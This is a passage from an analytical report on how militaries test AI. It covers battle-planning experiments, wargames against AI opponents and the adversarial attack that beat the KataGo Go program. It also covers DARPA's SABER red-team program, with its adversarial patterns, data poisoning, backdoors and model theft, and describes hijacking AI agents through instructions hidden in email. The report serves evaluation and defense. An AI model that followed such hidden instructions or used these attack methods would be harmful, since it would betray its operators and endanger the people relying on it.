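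| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft complete courses of action | 7 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for humans | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% for humans |

These accounts count teams rather than operators, so the table cannot give the number of people whose performance set the human baseline.

In the first experiment, crews worked through a scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). With the tools, they handled more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the run with the tools came second. Having half of the crews start with the tools would have separated the two effects, though practice alone is unlikely to explain gains this large.

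Officials have given different figures for the software's speed in the second experiment. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That makes the software about 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, put the speedup at sixteen-fold, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The lower figure may include the time people spent reading and choosing, which is the time that matters to a commander.

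Reading all the solutions these tools generate could take a long time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that one tool was right about 70 percent of the time, and that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of every 300 options would be wrong. Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and it takes an expert to catch subtle mistakes. Some tools ranked their suggestions and gave reasons, which reduces the reading only if the best options are near the top.

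During the 45-minute practice runs, developers often sat beside the operators and corrected their software on the spot. This is a good way to build a useful tool, but it meant that developers had adapted the tools to those operators and that kind of scenario before the final demonstration, so the results probably make the tools look better than they are.

*Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, reports that in the third experiment the AI tools took under a minute to write plans that accounted for fuel, risk, timing and routes. Ohlund's figure of "up to 90% faster" would mean about two minutes, compared with 19 for humans. The 97 percent is the result for the best of several tools, so it is subject to the winner's curse, and the account doesn't give the number of plans behind it. If judges had graded 33 plans and accepted 32, the conventional lower bound would be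 about 86 percent, still far above the 48 percent for humans.

It is harder to tell what the comparison means for a real headquarters. Ohlund said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organizers had deliberately taken people out of their normal work. The crews came mostly from air operations but had one hour, under pressure, to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use.

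Humans and machines received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could process them, but the time of under a minute does not include that work. A fairer comparison would start timing when the package arrives, since new data also arrive during a war. None of the tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. Because the simulation did not fully include weather, the organizers also had to announce airfield closures and delays themselves.

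The published measures also don't account for how an enemy would respond. The second experiment's scenario had a red side, but evaluators counted how many options were valid and how quickly they were produced. A valid plan that any competent opponent would predict scores as well as a surprising one. To measure exploitability, the Air Force would have to give the plans to a red team and let it respond.

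Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said the tools are "not perfect" but that operators wanted them "tomorrow", according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, which combined several tools. Analysts were still working on the data in July, but Ohlund reported that early trends in speed matched the previous results (Host 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). The next DASH, which the Air Force reported in September, put a Space Force member in charge of a mixed crew. According to Air Force Reserve Command, one of its aims was to validate a way of buying such software quickly.

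### Wargames against an AI opponent

In the Marine Corps "Mindgame" tournament, scheduled to run online from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, people will play against an AI opponent from Strategy Robot. The Marine Corps emphasizes that the opponent follows no script and adjusts its strategy during the game, according to Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*. The game runs on Command Professional Edition, software that simulates engagements from the end of the Second World War to the near future, mostly at the level of individual units and operations.

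The Marine Corps' "Fight Club" pits humans against AI in two scenarios, a fight between carrier strike groups and a drone swarm battle. Service members, government civilians, contractors and allied personnel could apply, with preference for those who already knew the software. Players may face the AI many times if licenses allow. To be ranked, they must finish at least five games in each scenario, and their final score combines the averages of their five best games in each, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026).

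This scoring rewards playing more games. If a player's results vary by luck alone, the best five of 20 games will average about 1.2 standard deviations higher than if the player had played only five. The rule makes sense if the purpose is to get officers to practice, but it is an unfair way to compare players because those with busy jobs have less time to play. It is also a poor measure of the AI because it leaves out most of the games the AI won.

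The university's other tournaments better control for advantages built into one side. In the qualifying rounds for its annual Commandant's Cup, each pair of players fights two games at once with sides swapped, so any such advantage cancels out, according to Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*.

The game records should be more useful than the standings because they can show every order a player gave and how the AI responded, over as many as four months of repeated attempts. That makes the tournament a search for exploits by motivated people, similar to the Diplomacy test in which experts repeatedly played the same program. Analysts can count how many games a player needs to start winning regularly and check whether the same trick works for others. The counts are meaningful only if Strategy Robot leaves its program unchanged or records each change. Players competing for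 prizes also have a motive to keep a good trick to themselves until the end, so analysts will have to look for it in the records.

Players can also discuss their games with a language model, which uses the game data to point out strengths and weaknesses. The model may give plausible advice about the wrong moments. Analysts tried several AI tools at the Naval War College's Global 21 game, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that such tools can struggle to identify which decisions mattered and to separate important events from background noise. The analysts kept the AI's findings apart from their own and compared them afterward. Mindgame's organizers could similarly have experienced players review a sample of games without seeing the model's comments, then compare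 the two.

In November 2025, the Air Force asked companies for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a wargame and play against people, alongside them or against one another. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service would use the same tools to explore plans for both the American and the enemy side (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He also admitted that wargamers don't really know how to represent the fog of war, even for their own side, and suggested that simulated commanders with distinct personalities might help.

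When one program plays both sides, its two copies share assumptions about what commanders notice and value, so the enemy copy may never produce the move that a Chinese officer would choose. Niewood said adversaries may think differently and may set different limits on their AI, and the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to find out how. Evidence about China is limited because its forces have fought no recent major war that Americans could observe.

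Ender's Foundry is the Pentagon's project for improving simulation. In a memorandum, Hegseth asked the project to speed up the "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", according to the Department of War. This means developers should use simulations to improve a system, and operators' experience should then be used to correct the simulation. To correct a dogfight simulator, for example, engineers would fly a maneuver on a real range, compare the recorded path with the predicted one and adjust the simulator until the two match.

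The memorandum's six-month deadline for a first demonstration with users fell on 9 July 2026. Little about the project's results is public, so its progress is hard to judge. Useful evidence would be predictions made before a field exercise and scored after it, including which tactic would win. A demonstration that a new simulator runs quickly or looks realistic would show very little.

### Chinese contests and AI opponents

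Chinese institutions have run similar contests since at least 2017. That year CASIA-Prophet, a wargaming program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven games to one at a national competition, according to Elsa Kania's *Learning Without Fighting* (2019). Kania, an American analyst who reads the Chinese sources, saw the contests partly as a way for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to learn about modern command without combat experience.

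The PLA also uses AI as an opposing force, which it calls a "blue force" because it reserves red for its own side. In June 2021 its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, reported that an AI pilot had shot down Fang Guoyu, an accomplished fighter pilot, in a simulator. Fang said that the AI was easy to beat at first, but that it learned from each fight and used his own moves against him. The account is meant to encourage other pilots and gives no overall win rate or details of what information the program received. The program may well have had the same information advantage as the AI in AlphaDogfight.

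In 2024, researchers at the PLA's Joint Operations College described a different use. They built an AI substitute for the senior commanders that large virtual exercises need, because real ones are rarely available, and limited its memory to imitate human forgetting. This is close to what Niewood wants. In 2025, a team at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using the DeepSeek language model had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task it said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the early DASH results, these figures measure speed, and outsiders can't tell from them whether the assessments were right.

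### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a much easier setting for AI than war. Both players see the whole board, the rules are precise, and a simulator can reproduce the game exactly. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned mainly by self-play and became far stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues nevertheless beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They ran the exploitability test described earlier, training a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo with about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the second program.

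Go players capture a group of stones by surrounding it and leaving it no adjacent empty points. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a large ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until a move or two before losing it, when it is too late to save the stones.

Once the researchers understood the method, people could use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The attack also worked on other Go programs, though the attacking program won only a few percent of its games against them without further training. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

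Rock-paper-scissors cycles are usually rarer among very strong players, but the Go attack is an exception that matters for red teams. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. An enemy can therefore defeat the champion of a simulated tournament while being much weaker in every other respect. Self-play doesn't easily find this kind of weakness because two strong copies of a system rarely steer a game toward the unusual positions that both misjudge.

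KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others by training a new attacker against each. The new attackers won 91 percent of their games against the version trained on the known positions, 81 percent against a version developed through repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and 78 percent against a version with a different kind of neural network. The defenses often stopped the old attacks, but most of the successful new ones were variations on the same ring attack.

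A military enemy would have a harder time than these researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the system. The enemy might get similar access by capturing a drone, stealing its software or buying a similar commercial model. A few recordings of the system in action might also be enough, given how easily Pelrine learned the ring attack.

An organizer who picks a champion through simulated tournaments can run the same test on it. The organizer should reward the red team only for beating that champion, even if the red team's attacker plays badly otherwise. After the developers fix a weakness, the red team has to train a new attacker, because replaying the old one would have made all three Go defenses look better than they were.

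## Red teams that attack the AI itself

Outside board games, an attack on an AI model has to reach the model through a camera, a radio link or a database. The class of attack determines how much the red team must know about the model and what the team must have access to.

### Classes of attack

The attacker can mislead a model by changing its input, often too slightly for a person to notice. To calculate the most damaging change, the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Security researchers call this white-box access. An attacker with gray-box access knows part of the design, and one with black-box access can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. An attacker with hidden-box access can do neither and has to practice on similar models. *SABER* (2026), a paper unrelated to the DARPA program of the same name, describes a black-box attack in which an AI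 agent learns to reword a robot's instructions. The paper measures the damage by the drop in the robot's task completion rate.

Some misleading inputs can be made without mathematics. Paul Scharre, an American defense analyst, gives the best-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on an account from Phil Root of DARPA. Engineers on a DARPA program called Squad X spent six days teaching a robot's software to detect people, while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they parked the robot in a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 meters away. The software detected none of them. Two somersaulted the whole way, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one covered himself in fir branches.

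The Marines had no access to the code, but they knew what the software had been trained on because they had supplied the examples. Those examples showed people walking, never somersaulting. The story is an official's recollection of a demonstration with old software, so it is no guide to current detection rates. It is better evidence about testing, because the Marines found in one day a weakness that six days of engineering had not exposed.

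A physical pattern is a misleading input that the attacker prints, paints or builds. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's electronics, but the pattern must work from many distances and angles and in changing light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews such attacks, including posters that blend into a road surface and make a car's software detect obstacles that don't exist. The posters worked on several detectors and in physical trials.

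Bad conditions can add to the effect. In one test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a car approached an altered stop sign in severe sun glare, and its software never reached the required level of performance. Small changes in the height of the sun made a large difference. A red team that tried a pattern at only one time of day could greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect.

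In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, or the model itself. That requires access to a database, a place where the system gathers its images, or the training software. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who alters stored data so that a vehicle performs worse in one environment but still does well on test ranges. That vehicle would pass an ordinary acceptance test. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears. Frequent retraining gives attackers more chances to poison a model, so the short update cycles that Hegseth wants increase the security risk.

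Attackers usually steal a model to prepare for another attack. They take the weights from a server or a captured machine, or query the model often enough to build a rough copy, and can then practice attacks in private, as the Go researchers did. Ordinary hacking may be the easiest way to attack the AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access to the network.

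Deceiving several sensors at once is harder than deceiving one. If an attacker can fool a camera, a thermal imager and a radar half the time each, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only one time in eight. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) recommends that the Pentagon combine sensor data properly, because this makes attacks much harder. The advantage shrinks if the software relies mostly on one sensor, or if all the data pass through one link that the attacker controls.

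Vehicles that share what they detect, as the members of a swarm would, can be deceived in another way. An attacker who controls one vehicle can send the others false objects or delete real ones. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a defense that estimates how far to trust each vehicle. The defense was worse at catching smaller attacks. It caught roughly 46 to 87 percent of attacks that altered one object, depending on the type of attack, and 77 to 94 percent of those that altered three, with a false alarm rate of about 1 to 2 percent.

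### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA created the SABER program because researchers have shown most of these attacks only under controlled conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the program's solicitation, notes that in published experiments the attacker usually has the model's weights and complete control over a single input. On a battlefield, the camera and the target both move, the light changes, and the sensor processes each image before the model receives it. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether real attacks come close to those rates.

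That bound applies only to attacks on the model, and an enemy can combine methods. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, program manager Bastian's (2025) briefing to bidders, marks eight points of attack between the landscape a sensor photographs and the software that acts on the image. Bastian writes that no work had yet combined physical, cyber, electronic and AI attacks into the tactics an operational red team needs. The Pentagon also had no suitable tools, no test range for such teams and no guidelines for certifying them. He said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

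DARPA's earlier GARD program developed ways to evaluate attacks on machine vision, according to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026).

### SABER's teams and exercises

SABER runs for 24 months, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises, and a final two months for writing up the tactics and tools. Contractors develop the attacks and combine them into one toolkit. A government team uses the toolkit against existing AI systems that other developers lend to the program.

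| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Program months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imagers, GPS, lidar (laser ranging), radar | Cameras, possibly thermal imagers |
| Approach to the target area | Along fairly predictable paths | From any direction |
| Blue side's goal | Raise average speed without a driver | Complete more reconnaissance and strike missions |
| Red side's goal | Lower average speed | Make more missions fail |

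The red team has to deceive more sensors on the ground vehicle, but it can predict roughly where the vehicle will drive and place a pattern there. The drone has fewer sensors but might approach a pattern from any angle.

The ground vehicles probably come from RACER, DARPA's program for fast off-road driving. A bidder names RACER in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA does not correct the bidder. The drones carry AI so they can finish a mission after jamming cuts the operator's link, so an enemy who expects this has a reason to attack the AI as well as the link.

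Each exercise includes four experiments, each about a week long, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives DARPA a baseline, and adds the new tools in the later ones. DARPA wants conditions to be as realistic as possible, including a working system for retraining the models, so that the red team can try to poison it.

The red team starts with no passwords, weights or existing backdoors. It receives general information about the target, and DARPA says in the FAQ that it will vary the level of access from white-box to hidden-box. Varying access is one of the best features of the design, because the owner can concentrate on guarding the weights if an attack works only with them, but secrecy won't help much if the attack also works against a system that the red team has never queried.

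DARPA also bars the red team from hacking a vehicle's steering directly, though the team may make the vehicle steer wrongly by hacking it to corrupt the data its perception software receives. This restriction keeps the results focused on AI, but a real enemy wouldn't follow it. The program looks for weaknesses and doesn't cover defenses, apart from giving feedback to the developers.

SABER is the Pentagon's main public program for attacking battlefield AI. DARPA tells bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently rather than as a swarm, though it has not ruled out experiments with swarms. SABER may therefore never test the communication that Swarm Forge's entrants depend on.

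### The score, and what is known so far

DARPA calls its score AI red team effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (θ_P·*P* + θ_T·*T* + θ_C·*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, which DARPA rescales to lie between zero and one. The three θ weights add up to one and reflect how much each element matters in the operation. A lower *P*, *T* or *C* raises *R*. DARPA expects *R* to exceed its baseline by 10 percent in the third month of an exercise, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth.

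Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 miles an hour normally and 12 under attack, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 1/0.5, or 2. The 40 percent target is then 2.8. The red team can reach it without slowing the vehicle any further, because halving its time and cost raises *R* to 2.86. That may be a real gain, since an enemy can use a cheap, quick attack often.

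Equal weights would also let an attack that had no effect outscore the one that cut the vehicle's speed by 40 percent. If the useless attack took almost no time or money, it would have a *P* of 1 and score about 3. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, the useless attack scores 1.25 and the effective one 1.75. DARPA has left the weights open so that they can suit each exercise, and it should give performance a high weight before the red team starts work.

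As DARPA acknowledges, the score also measures the red team more directly than the vehicle. If *R* rises by 40 percent over nine months, the team may just have become better at attacking a vehicle that is as vulnerable as before. The rise would not prove that the new tools caused the improvement, because the team also gains experience with the vehicle in every experiment. Comparing the team with a second one that had the same practice but only the old tools would separate the two effects.

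DARPA hoped to start in early November 2025, but the first publicly known contracts date from February 2026. Lockheed Martin's, worth about $4.7 million, runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, and DARPA received 51 bids, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million to develop attack techniques. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests.

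If the program's schedule began with Lockheed Martin's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June 2026 and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA has published no results and may never publish many, because participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything. The Pentagon's operational test office and U.S. Cyber Command are among the offices meant to take over the methods, so the program could change military testing without outsiders learning how well the attacks worked.

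### Crowds against chatbots

SABER also excludes generative AI, where red teams look for different problems. *RedPhys* (2026) explains that a red team attacking a chatbot usually looks for harmful content, while one attacking a robot looks for functional failures such as a wrong prediction or a botched task.

CDAO has tested language models by recruiting many people to attack them. It ran one such exercise in spring 2024 and offered cash rewards. In a later pilot that ended in January 2025, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compare three language models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. They tested the models on summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 vulnerabilities.

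Clinicians make good testers because they can notice when a summary omits a dangerous drug allergy, which a computer scientist might miss. The total of 800 reported problems is hard to interpret, because twice as many participants would probably have reported more problems in the same models, and several people may have found the same one. To compare the three models, CDAO would need the number of attempts on each and the share that succeeded.

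The findings may be more useful as test material. CDAO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that CDAO expects to turn them into benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools. The benchmarks will work only if CDAO keeps part of the data secret from the vendors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the office to go further and red-team systems before deployment. Such testing has become more urgent since the pilot because the department's own chatbot platform is now in wide use.

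Civilian institutes in Britain and the United States study hijacking, a form of attack that matters more for AI agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. The company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI center analyzed the data with Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. An agent that helps to plan battles would read messages and reports from many sources, some of which the enemy could tamper with. SABER excludes the models behind such agents, and CDAO's pilot covered only medicine.

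The British Foreign Office also paid for RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to tell who was responsible. For example, a government whose warning system suddenly fails may not know whether the cause is a software fault or the start of a war. A red team that records what its attacks look like to the defender would help with that problem.

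### What AI red-teaming should cover

Researchers disagree about whether red-teaming AI is a new discipline. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a branch of cyber red-teaming, in which hired attackers break into computer networks. Real attackers, they write, go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. A team that tests only the model therefore fails to imitate an adversary, which is a red team's purpose.

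Their evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported basic steps such as agreeing on the scope beforehand or scanning the system for weak points. Papers are an imperfect record of what working teams do, but the split is striking. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, the National Academies also favor close ties between the fields, because they consider strong cybersecurity the first line of defense against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

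Sinha and colleagues accept that flaws in AI models can be harder to fix than ordinary security holes. A programmer can often repair an ordinary hole with a small change to the code, whereas a decade of research has made little progress against images designed to mislead AI models. They recommend adding layers of protection around a model that will remain fallible. For a drone, that might mean requiring a second sensor to confirm a target before a strike.

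When an AI model sits inside a drone, an enemy can also attack the drone's radios, databases and update servers. For such systems, there is little merit in some researchers' objection that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also want to borrow from cybersecurity, but they argue that AI red-teaming has become far too narrow. Red teams began as a way to question plans, they say, and a team that attacks a finished product starts work after the most important decisions have been made. They want red teams to ask at the outset whether the task needs AI at all, then follow the system through design, data collection, use and retirement. They would also combine red-teaming with ordinary testing, because red-teaming is only a small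 part of what makes a system safe. They concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems whose behavior is probabilistic.

Red teams and routine tests find different faults. A drone whose AI was never trained on images of snow may fail in winter without any enemy. A team that imitates hackers might never notice, while routine tests in snow would expose the fault in a day. But routine tests would not find a poisoned database. Sinha and colleagues are right about whom a military red team should recruit, and SABER follows their advice by combining several kinds of attacker. Majumdar and colleagues are right that a red team's report can't replace the rest of the test program. SABER can't follow their advice because it attacks existing systems, so somebody else in the Pentagon has to ask whether a vehicle should rely on AI before its developers build it.

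### What a successful or failed attack proves

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists in that version of the system, under those conditions and at that level of access, but it doesn't show how often an enemy would succeed. An attack that works with only hidden-box access is more worrying, because an enemy could do the same with very little intelligence about the system.

A failed attack proves much less. If ten attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent, by the same formula that applies to flawless sorties. At a 25 percent success rate, an enemy who could make five independent attempts would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the methods that the red team tried, and most engineers would not have thought of the Marines' cardboard box. Failure is most reassuring when the attackers had the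 model's weights, plenty of time and freedom to change their approach.

A red team can also mistake a small effect for a failed attack. If an attack cuts a drone's mission success rate from 80 to 70 percent, a red team needs about 290 missions with the attack and 290 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Flying them all in a week would take more than 80 flights a day. SABER's week-long experiments are therefore suited to finding attacks that cripple a system, and are likely to miss many with smaller effects.

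## Competitions to discover drone swarm tactics

The vehicles in SABER work alone, but the members of a swarm have to divide a job among themselves, and how they do it can decide a fight. Early military demonstrations taught little about this. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, the Navy's SWARM trials sent about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple maneuvers, and its LOCUST drones flew choreographed ones. Choreographed maneuvers can't reveal a new tactic, because a person has already chosen every move.

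### OFFSET

DARPA's OFFSET program (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the first large, systematic search for swarm tactics. DARPA wanted a small infantry unit to be able to direct up to 250 aircraft and ground robots in a city, where buildings block radio signals and lines of sight.

The program broke each mission into layers. Securing a city block might require several tactics, such as isolating a building. Each tactic combined simple group behaviors, such as spreading out, following a leader or circling a point. Below those, algorithms told each robot where to go.

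The lowest layer, which assigns robots to positions, can matter as much as the tactic. Suppose two robots have to block a building's north and south doors. Robot 1 is 40 meters from the north door and 50 from the south door, while robot 2 is 45 meters from the north door and 90 from the south door. If the robot closest to a door always takes it, robot 1 goes north and robot 2 has to travel 90 meters. An algorithm that considers both robots together sends robot 2 north and robot 1 south, so neither travels more than 50 meters. The order "isolate the building" is the same in both cases, but the people inside have much less time to escape in the second.

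Reusable behaviors also make the search very large. Stringing together five behaviors from a set of 12 gives 12^5, or 248,832, possible tactics. Running each one 20 times would take nearly five million trials, more than a field team could finish in a lifetime. The simulator described earlier completes 120,000 five-minute fights an hour, so it would need about 41 hours.

DARPA therefore planned a virtual environment built like a computer game. Players would assemble tactics, try them in simulated missions and see their results on a leaderboard. An online exchange would store tactics and behaviors so that other developers could reuse and modify them. Competition and sharing conflict in this design, since a player who shares a winning tactic helps rivals to beat it.

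DARPA brought new ideas into the program through "sprints", short contracts it offered about every six months. Each sprint focused on one or two topics, such as tactics, autonomy or how people direct a swarm. For the first, DARPA asked for tactics that 50 robots could use to isolate a target within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. Two larger contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built the swarms and added the sprint teams' work to them.

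The contractors then took the swarms to military training sites for six field experiments, roughly six months apart. The last, at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in November 2021, involved more than 300 platforms. This schedule gave developers a deadline and a regular check on the simulator, and it let them take tactics that failed in the field back to the game.

The clearest published finding is about the workload of the person commanding Raytheon BBN's swarm of more than 100 vehicles. A group led by Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, found that the commander's estimated workload often rose above the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. One trained person can evidently direct a very large swarm, at least when the enemy doesn't add to the workload. In OFFSET, printed markers on buildings represented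 many of the hazards and hostile people, so those threats couldn't move or change tactics.

DARPA published much less about which tactics worked, and no service is publicly known to have adopted any of them as doctrine, the written principles and methods by which a force trains and fights. In March 2026, more than four years after OFFSET ended, CDAO wrote that the United States lacked the doctrine to use cheap robots in large numbers. This is most likely because no infantry unit owned a swarm, and a unit has little reason to learn tactics for equipment that exists only as a research prototype.

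### The live-explosive demonstration of January 2026

Swarm Forge began on 8 January 2026, a day before Hegseth signed the memorandum that ordered it. At Camp Blanding in Florida, a small group of combat troops launched four first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by video, toward a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led, and the other three hit their targets almost simultaneously. Officials called it the first drone swarm with live explosives on American soil, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). A defense official said that a single operator had commanded three types of drone through a common communication system, but did not say whether or how the swarm used AI.

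Other accounts disagree about who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that the lead drone will identify what to hit. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told a reporter that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). This matters for a project about AI because, if a person picked the three tanks, the software only assigned a drone to each and timed the strikes, which is useful but much easier than finding targets. Auterion also gives a different date for the event, 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*.

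Three hits out of three show only that the true hit rate is probably above 37 percent, by the formula for trials without a failure. That estimate assumes the strikes were independent, but the three drones shared a leader, a network and the same Florida weather.

Inflatable tanks are also flawed as targets. Armies use them as decoys, so a swarm that attacks one without hesitation has arguably done what the enemy wanted. An organizer could learn more by mixing real vehicles with inflatable ones and counting how many drones the swarm wastes on the decoys.

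Still, the demonstration had practical value. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run it, told DefenseScoop that restrictions had prevented this kind of testing at many American bases. Special operations forces, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal specialists practiced launching armed drones together, and they now have a range where they can do it again.

### What Swarm Forge asks companies to build

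CDAO invited proposals on 16 March 2026. It asked for drones weighing up to about 55 pounds that could work together where the enemy jams or blocks communications. It wanted software that responds to events instead of following a script, with control spread across the swarm so that losing one drone doesn't stop the rest.

Companies had to fly at least four aircraft at a time, a sensible minimum for a small company but a weak test of coordination. Four drones form six pairs that might have to exchange messages or avoid each other, while the 300 drones in OFFSET's final experiment form 44,850. Real swarms limit these interactions by having each drone communicate only with its neighbors, but that method can fail in ways that never appear among four aircraft.

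The swarm must also include drones from more than one manufacturer, and CDAO wants command software and autonomy that work across vendors. This makes the military less dependent on any one supplier. It also helps the military discover tactics, because a commander can combine one company's long-range scout with another's attack drone. The drawback is that companies have to open parts of their software to competitors at an event where they are competing for contracts.

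Another desired feature is "in-field learning", which DefenseScoop describes as the ability to adjust confidence thresholds and target categories during a mission. For example, a drone's software might score each vehicle on how much it resembles a tank and report a target only if the score exceeds 0.8. In a group of 100 vehicles, 10 of them tanks, it might report seven tanks and two trucks. If the threshold fell to 0.6, it might report nine tanks but also nine trucks, so half of its reports would be wrong.

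A test at a threshold of 0.8 would therefore not apply to the same drone an hour later at 0.6. Testers can require each company to declare the lowest and highest thresholds its software may use, then test at both. They would have to do the same for new target categories, which is harder because the software might add one that nobody has tested.

CDAO wants operators to intervene as little as possible while the systems remain under "meaningful human command". These requirements are compatible if the operator sets the goal, the area and the permitted targets beforehand, but they conflict when the situation changes and the swarm has to request permission. A Crucible could measure this conflict by recording how often each swarm requested permission, how long the operator took to answer, and what the operator knew at the time.

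### What is known about Crucible 2

CDAO held Crucible 2 at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June 2026, with Special Operations Command and DIU among its partners. It received a record 133 submissions and accepted 25 companies, including Anduril, Auterion, Helsing, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Shield AI. Jamison said that some companies would fly and others would only watch, and that all would receive contracts to continue.

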